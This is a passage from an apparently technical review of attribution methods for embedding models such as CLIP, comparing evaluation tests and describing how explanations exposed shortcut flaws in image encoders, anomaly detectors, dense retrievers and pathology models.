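where $k$ runs over the named objects, "in" refers to pairs of the word with patches of its own photograph, and "out" to pairs with all other patches. For example, if a word has scores of 3 and −1 inside its photograph and −2 and 2 outside, then 5 of the total 8 count as correct, which gives 0.625.

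These are the averages over 500 inputs for one version of CLIP:

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Grad-ECLIP is a first-order method that uses gradients, so it gives each patch a single score that applies to every word. Its poor results follow almost entirely from the formula. If all scores are positive, a patch can count as correct for at most one of the named objects, so the highest possible result is 1 for one object, 0.50 for two, 0.33 for three and 0.25 for four. Grad-ECLIP is close to these limits with two or more objects, and it can exceed 0.25 with four only because some scores are negative. The test confirms that a single heatmap can't show which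 word belongs to which object, but it provides little evidence about whether Grad-ECLIP's heatmap is accurate.

The level expected by chance also depends on the signs of the scores. Baniecki and colleagues give it as 0.25, which is correct when all scores are positive. Scores with random signs would average 0.5, because half of those inside would be positive and half of those outside would be negative. Integrated Jacobians and FIxLIP are also far above 0.5, but by a smaller margin than above 0.25.

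### Why the ranking reverses

In the pointing game with four objects, integrated Jacobians scored higher than every version of FIxLIP. In the insertion and deletion test on 1,000 captioned photographs, FIxLIP did best and integrated Jacobians did not rank the tokens well. Rank correlations showed a similar gap, with methods that do not learn from masked inputs reaching only about 0.5.

Baniecki and colleagues think this is because integrated Jacobians scores only pairs of a patch and a word, not single tokens or pairs within the same input. Suppose two patches show the same dog. Both may match the word "dog" strongly, but hiding one hardly changes the similarity while the other is visible. A negative score for the pair of patches can represent this overlap, but scores for patch-word pairs cannot.

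The toy encoder shows the same effect. The table lists the cosine similarity after hiding one of the four features in the two inputs, next to the predictions from integrated Jacobians and from the Shapley-Taylor scores, which include pairs within an input as FIxLIP does:

| Hidden feature | True similarity | Integrated Jacobians | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 0.990 | 0.443 | 0.529 |
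| $x'_1$ | 0.949 | 0.190 | 0.501 |
| $x'_2$ | 0.894 | 0.759 | 0.465 |
| $x_1$ | 0.800 | 0.506 | 0.401 |

The Shapley-Taylor predictions are too low but in the right order, so for sets of three features they contribute the largest possible difference to the area, $0.990 - 0.800 = 0.190$. Integrated Jacobians predicts the highest similarity without $x'_2$ and the lowest without $x'_1$, which contributes $0.894 - 0.949 = -0.055$. Its scores add up exactly to the original similarity and correctly divide the dot product while holding the lengths of the embeddings constant, but those lengths change when a feature is removed.

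The pointing game counts only pairs of a patch and a word, so the missing scores do not lower the result for integrated Jacobians. It is reasonable to prefer integrated Jacobians for finding which part of the image matches a word. FIxLIP is the better choice for predicting what happens when parts of both inputs are removed. Moeller and colleagues' own deletion test does not contradict this, since they changed one input at a time and did not compare their method with FIxLIP or Shapley interactions.

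### Tests that resemble the method

FIxLIP fits its scores by minimising the error of $\hat{v}(M)$ on randomly masked inputs. The first test measures how well those scores predict the similarity of inputs masked in the same way, and the insertion and deletion test uses the same masking operation. Integrated Jacobians does not use masked inputs of this kind, because it averages gradients along a path to the reference. FIxLIP's better results in these tests therefore show that its simple formula fits CLIP's response to masking, which is not guaranteed, although the fit gets worse for larger inputs. The tests cannot show whether CLIP's response to masked inputs is a good guide to how it compares complete ones.

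The pointing game does not have this problem, because FIxLIP receives no information about which photograph belongs to which word. FIxLIP's developers also reported that a competitor beat their method on this test, which makes the result more convincing. The test's weakness is that it assumes which answers are right. If CLIP really treats a cat as partial evidence for the word "dog", the test counts an accurate positive score between the two as a mistake.

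The 2026 tests of ProxySHAP reused the FIxLIP game and scored the explanations by the same measure, the area between the curves. They are useful for comparing ways of estimating the scores, but they are not an independent check of FIxLIP, because four of the six ProxySHAP researchers had also worked on FIxLIP.

Similar conflicts exist for attribution in general. Sarpong and Commey cite evaluations that disagreed about which method is most faithful on the same benchmarks. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to its assumptions, such as the reference input and how features are removed. The same seems true of test results, so many rankings would be easier to interpret if papers stated which masks the test used and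 whether the method had learned from similar ones.

Realistic changes to the input can make tests less dependent on masks. For example, Moeller and colleagues created their captions with one wrong object partly in response to criticism of deletion tests. The altered captions were ordinary sentences and were not used to set any method's scores. This test is more natural, but it covers only one kind of change, and the team used it to study CLIP rather than to compare attribution methods.

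### Noise and random weights

A robustness test checks whether small changes to an input leave its explanation mostly unchanged. Meijer and Bos added random noise to an image 20 times, with a standard deviation of 10% of the pixel range, and measured the average change in the Distance Explainer map. This average change, or sensitivity, was 0.06 for a bee compared with a fly and 0.04 for two bees. They consider both low because typical values lie between 0 and 1.

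The test used the same random masks each time, so the result leaves out the variation that comes from drawing new ones. In the comparison of the bee and the fly, with 500 masks as in this test, a pixel's score varied with a standard deviation of 0.064 from new masks alone. A bad method can also easily have low sensitivity, since one that returned the same map for every image would have a perfect score of zero. Conversely, if noise changes which features an encoder uses, a faithful explanation should change too.

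Randomisation tests detect methods whose results don't depend on the model's weights. Meijer and Bos shuffled the weights of VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, one more layer at a time, and compared the new maps with the original. When they started at the output, the rank correlation dropped to 0.09 after the first layer and then stayed between −0.27 and 0.28. When they started at the input, it was 0.30 after the first layer and mostly close to zero after that. The maps therefore depend on what the network has learned, rather than just tracing edges in the photograph.

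Shuffling a single layer and leaving the others intact gave less clear results. The correlation was above 0.5 for half of the layers and reached 0.92 for one. This could mean that the map does not reflect some changes to the network, or that shuffling those layers barely affected the distances between the masked images and the reference. Measuring how much the distances changed would help to distinguish these explanations.

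Distance Explainer uses only the network's outputs, so it would be surprising if its maps stayed the same after all the network's weights were randomized. The test is more demanding for relevance propagation, which has its own rules for passing scores through each layer. It can reveal failures like the one Sixt and colleagues found, where many such methods ignore the later layers. Passing the test shows that an explanation depends on the weights, but the explanation could still be wrong.

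### Agreement with people

Hamilton and colleagues left out human ratings because people tend to prefer compact or smooth explanations.

Their test with object outlines shows that a method can agree more with people than another and still be less faithful to the model. For the encoder VGG-11, integrated gradients on the feature map had an average overlap of 0.73 with the human outlines, compared with 0.67 for Kernel SHAP. In the second-order faithfulness test on the same encoder, Kernel SHAP scored 0.71 and integrated gradients 0.69. Hamilton and colleagues say that the overlap does not directly measure the quality of an explanation but is useful for people who want to transfer labels from one image to another.

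Moeller and colleagues' test with object boxes also relies on human annotations. On COCO photographs with OpenAI's CLIP, integrated Jacobians did far better than Interaction-CAM, the best alternative. The weakest alternative put its highest score in the right box only 21% of the time. The results depend on the encoder as well as the method, since they also improved when the team fine-tuned CLIP and left the attribution method unchanged. Moeller and colleagues interpret this as an improvement in the encoder, which is reasonable if the method is accurate, but they used the same annotations as evidence of the method's accuracy.

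Individual examples are even weaker evidence, because it is easy to find one that makes a favoured method look good. Opitz and colleagues used different sentences to illustrate each kind of text explanation so that readers would not rank the methods from a single case.

User studies are rare. Meijer and Bos say it is still unclear whether their maps help non-experts, and they suggest testing this with different groups. Baniecki and colleagues also leave FIxLIP's usability to future work, though they cite user studies by Liang and colleagues to support showing people interactions between words and image regions. The vote on RELAX maps and the interviews about PAIR-X, described earlier, recorded which explanations people preferred. A more useful study would show people an encoder's correct and incorrect matches and measure whether an explanation helps them tell which are correct.

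## Can these explanations expose a flawed embedding model?

An encoder can give two inputs similar embeddings because they share irrelevant features, and an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal this. In their Clever Hans study, Kauffmann and colleagues used attribution to look for such flaws in models applied to medical scans, photographs and industrial inspection. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, but the numbers below are from the 2024 preprint.

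### Text on X-rays

The team simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when scans of infected patients were scarce. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from one hospital, all negative, with 535 scans, 342 of them positive, from a public GitHub collection that drew on many sources. They embedded the scans with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions, and trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to detect COVID-19.

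The classifier's balanced accuracy, which weights positive and negative scans equally, was 88.6%. The classifier labelled all the negative hospital scans in the test set correctly, but it labelled 10 of the 25 negative GitHub scans (40%) as positive. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 60%.

The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because every positive scan came from GitHub. A classifier that recognised only the source, and called every GitHub scan positive and the rest negative, would be right about all 70 positive test scans and 45 of the 70 negative ones, giving a balanced accuracy of 82%.

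Using BiLRP, the pair attribution version of relevance propagation, Kauffmann and colleagues found that the similarity between positive scans came from text-like annotations on both images, not from the lungs. The classifier they used, a linear support vector machine, can inherit this problem directly, because its output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training scans $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\langle \phi(x), \phi(x_i)\rangle + \theta .$$

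Annotations that make a new scan similar to positive training scans also push the diagnosis towards positive. Ordinary LRP on the classifier confirmed that it used annotations for both diagnoses. The evidence against COVID-19 tended to come from markings in the upper right corner. The classifier probably mislabelled so many negative GitHub scans because their markings differed from those on the hospital's scans.

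The combined dataset also contributed to the problem, because a scan's source was correlated with its diagnosis. A classifier built on a better encoder might still have learned to recognise the source from something else, such as contrast. The team repaired other models in the study but not PubMedCLIP, so we don't know how much of the 40% would remain without the sensitivity to text. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article by the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, attributes that sensitivity to CLIP itself, so other models derived from CLIP could have the same weakness.

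### Logos, people and fish

The team next examined three general image encoders: CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which resembles SimCLR. They trained linear classifiers on the embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, and compared them with a network trained on labels in the usual way. The table shows the accuracies in percent:

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
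|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

For two photographs of garbage trucks, BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity score to a text logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. To test whether the logo affected classification, the researchers added a similar one to all 400 test images, so that it no longer indicated the type of truck. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, or 18 images, while the other encoders' accuracy barely changed. On these images, more than half of CLIP's errors were other kinds of truck mislabelled as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% of the other encoders' errors.

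This is convincing evidence that the logo influenced the classifier. The discovery is less impressive because earlier work had already reported that ordinary classifiers use logos to recognise garbage trucks. BiLRP showed that an encoder trained without those labels has the same problem.

The fish results are harder to interpret. When people were holding the fish, SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the people's bodies and CLIP matched their faces. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore tested the classifiers on images with people, reweighted so that a person's presence no longer indicated the species. Accuracy fell most for Barlow Twins. But every encoder's accuracy also fell below its original level on images without people, and all except Barlow Twins did worse on those images than on images with people. The network trained on labels showed the same pattern, although its heatmaps focused on the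 fish. The changed mix of species probably accounts for part of the drop.

The types of error are more informative. Over 70% of the errors that SimCLR and Barlow Twins made on images with people were fish mislabelled as one of the six species most often photographed with people, compared with 55% for the network trained on labels.

The training methods plausibly explain these flaws. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the centre is visible in most crops. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text and faces are useful clues for that task. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the flaws come more from how the encoders learn than from the data. Their comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes, because CLIP was also trained on a different collection of images.

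### Noise in product photographs

For industrial inspection, the team used the squared-distance detector described earlier to compare photographs with images of intact products. They studied the five of the 15 products in the MVTec-AD dataset for which the detector's F1 score was above 0.9. The detector relied partly on high frequencies, which contained wood grain, toothbrush bristles and the text on capsules, but the defects were mostly in the middle frequencies.

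If fine noise contributes to the anomaly score, removing the noise should lower the score. The researchers checked this by shrinking the photographs with different software that smoothed out fine detail, a step called antialiasing. Although this improved the images, the average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%.

For example, suppose noise in a new photograph and noise in the stored one each add 5 to their squared distance, and a defect adds 4. Intact products score 10 and defective ones 14, so a threshold of 12 separates them. If new photographs no longer contain noise, the scores drop to 5 and 9, and the detector misses every defect. Lowering the threshold to 7 would fix this, but someone would first have to notice the problem. Real photographs also vary in noise, so there may be no single threshold that works as well.

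### Testing the diagnosis with repairs

If an explanation has identified the cause of a failure, removing that cause should prevent the failure. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Removing one map raised the accuracy on trucks with added logos from 80.5% to 83.8%. Removing five raised it to 85.0%, almost the same as the 85.2% on the original photographs. When they removed 20, both accuracies fell to 81.2%.

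For the industrial detectors, they blurred every image before training and testing. The table shows the average F1 scores, including two detectors that replace the squared differences between pixels, and PatchCore, which compares embeddings of image patches:

| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing | Original, with blur | New, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
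| Absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The CLIP repair strongly supports the diagnosis, because removing the suspected maps fixed the predicted failure without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. Removing the same number of maps at random would be a useful comparison.

The blurring result is partly due to the test's design. Antialiasing and blurring both remove fine detail, so images resized by the two methods are bound to look alike once blurred. Blurring also hardly ever reduced the F1 scores on the original images, which is more informative. The detectors evidently did not need the fine detail to find these defects, though the result might be different for hairline cracks.

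Neither repair shows how common such flaws are, and the BiLRP figures cover only a handful of image pairs. Attribution is also not always necessary, since anyone who knew where the X-rays came from could have found the 40% error rate by calculating accuracy separately for each source. It is more valuable when nobody has recorded the relevant groups, because a heatmap can suggest a feature that nobody had thought to check.

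### Detectors that agree for different reasons

An earlier study tried to measure the problem across whole datasets. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, used images in which the anomalous pixels were known, and defined

$$\text{Clever Hans score} = \text{detection accuracy} - \text{explanation accuracy}.$$

Detection accuracy is the AUC, the probability that an anomalous image gets a higher score than a normal one. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the anomalous pixels. One of the study's three detectors, a deep one-class model, measures how far an embedding is from a central point. It had an AUC of 96.4% for toothbrushes but an explanation accuracy of about 20%, which gave it a Clever Hans score of 76.

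A detector can get a high Clever Hans score even if it used the right features. Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels and the heatmap highlights 25 of them equally and nothing else. The cosine similarity between the heatmap and the defect is 0.5, so a perfect detector would score 50 even though every highlighted pixel is part of the defect. A detector that guesses at random would also score 50 if its heatmap missed the defect entirely. The score is useful for finding cases to inspect, but it does not distinguish wrong reasons from incomplete explanations.

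The individual heatmaps make a better case, and the 2020 study traces the errors to the design of each detector:

- With many pixels, a kernel density estimate behaves much like the distance to the average normal image. Wood grain varies from one piece to the next, so ordinary grain across the whole image can outweigh a small hole.
- An autoencoder may reconstruct a defect more accurately than some normal parts. In one image of a contaminated bottle, the high scores were on the bottle's outer edge instead of the contamination.
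- A deep one-class model can lose information about an anomaly when it computes the embedding. In an image of a broken zipper, it relied mostly on the edge of the fabric.

More training data would not necessarily solve these problems, and the data can also cause them. About one fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, have a watermark in the lower left corner, and *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) found that a one-class detector had learned to respond to it.

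Ruff and colleagues compared nine detectors on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits altered in 15 ways. When the alteration inverted vertical stripes at the sides of the image, all nine had an AUC of at least 99.9%. LRP heatmaps for three of them looked quite different. The kernel density estimate highlighted the stripes and parts of the digit, the deep one-class model emphasised vertical edges, and the autoencoder also highlighted the corners of the image. Their AUCs on other alterations, in percent, show that they are far from interchangeable:

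| Alteration | Kernel density estimate | Deep one-class model | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Brightness | 100.0 | 13.7 | 100.0 |
| Fog | 62.1 | 17.4 | 100.0 |
| Translation | 76.2 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| Scale | 5.0 | 79.8 | 40.4 |

An AUC below 50% means that the detector usually scored the altered digits as more normal than the unaltered ones. The one-class model's failure on brightness fits its emphasis on edges, since brightening an image adds few new edges. The heatmaps suggested this weakness, but testing more kinds of anomaly measured it directly.

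Repairs can also have ambiguous results. On photographs of wood, the kernel density estimate had the best AUC of the nine detectors, 94.7%, but its heatmap for a stained piece of wood highlighted the grain instead of the stain. Ruff and colleagues changed the detector in a way that amounts to blurring the images horizontally. The average explanation accuracy rose only from 0.34 to 0.38, and the AUC fell to 87%. They consider the lower AUC a more realistic estimate of performance on new data. They may be right, but the blur may also have removed useful information. Confirming their interpretation would take new photographs in which grain and defects are unrelated.

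In the 2020 study, Kauffmann and colleagues averaged the standardised scores of their three detectors so that the detectors' weaknesses might offset each other. The combined detector had a lower AUC on industrial images than the deep one-class model alone, but also a lower Clever Hans score. They ranked it first overall. Neither number measures how the detector performs when conditions change, which determines whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

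### From examples to measured biases in search

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used attribution to generate hypotheses about dense retrievers, which are encoders that find documents by comparing embeddings. They then tested the hypotheses in controlled experiments. Their attribution tool, DecompX, writes each embedding as a sum of contributions from its tokens, so the dot product of two embeddings splits into contributions from pairs of tokens, much as it splits into pairs of features for a linear encoder.

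The team examined 60 failed searches and noticed several patterns. For example, a retriever did not match "esteban gomez" with "estevao gomes", a variant of the same name. Names near the start of a document counted for more, and repeating a name raised the score. The answer to a question often contributed less to the score than the name of the person or thing the question was about.

Sixty failures can't show how strongly a retriever favours such features, so for each of 250 questions the researchers built pairs of documents that differed in only one respect. In some pairs, the sentence with the answer came at the beginning of one document and at the end of the other. In others, one document used the name exactly as it appeared in the question and the other used a variant. The retrievers consistently favoured early answers, exact matches, repeated names and short documents. The reported t-statistics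 measure how consistent these preferences were across questions, not how much they would affect the ranking of ordinary search results.

Finally, the team combined the biases by comparing two documents. One repeated the name in the question but didn't contain the answer, while the other had the answer among eight unrelated sentences. The eight retrievers they tested preferred the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. The documents were designed to exploit several weaknesses at once, so the result shows how easily someone could mislead a retriever rather than how often normal searches fail. When the researchers added a false answer to the misleading document and gave it to a language model, the model did worse than with no document.

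Other researchers have found further shortcuts. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) cites evidence that retrievers favour formal writing and that their embeddings can encode gender. It also investigates how a preference for AI-generated text changes during training.

Users can also combine attribution scores across many inputs. *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (2025) adds up each word's scores over the 25 highest-ranked documents for a query. For image classifiers, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by their attribution scores across a dataset, then compares the rankings of different models. If the ranking for a diagnostic model closely matches that of a model trained to predict a patient's sex, the diagnostic model may be using sex as a shortcut.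 This comparison provides a statistical test based on many heatmaps, but the user has to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand.

### Hospital signatures in pathology

The largest recent audits concern encoders for microscope images of tissue. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which can affect the embeddings. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that only one of ten encoders represented biological features more strongly than differences between hospitals. Many classification errors came from images whose embeddings were close to those of another class from the same hospital.

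*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the audit to 20 encoders, with images from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index measures whether an image's neighbours in the embedding space tend to share its biology or its hospital. Every encoder had robustness deficits, and simple classifiers could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy, as BIFOLD reports. Recovering the hospital alone does not show that a diagnosis depends on it, but the team also found diagnostic errors, including a clearly malignant sample that a model labelled as normal because the model had associated the sample's hospital with healthy tissue.

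These audits used hospital labels instead of attribution. That was probably the better choice, since a difference in staining affects the whole image and a heatmap might just highlight the tissue. The labels also let the researchers measure the problem across thousands of images and compare encoders directly.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours and found that some performed well despite changes in staining and scanning, especially when their training included a few slides with different stains.

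Repairs have also improved. Kömen and colleagues reduced hospital-related errors without retraining the encoders, but could not eliminate them. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised the average robustness index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87 and found no loss of performance on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) improved every encoder it tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, although tissue classes became slightly less distinct in one dataset.

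Kauffmann and colleagues favour repairing the encoder in this way because it benefits every model built on the encoder. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) leaves the encoder unchanged and instead makes the diagnostic model on top of it more robust. This is more practical for a hospital that can't retrain the encoder, but the work has to be repeated for each new diagnostic task.
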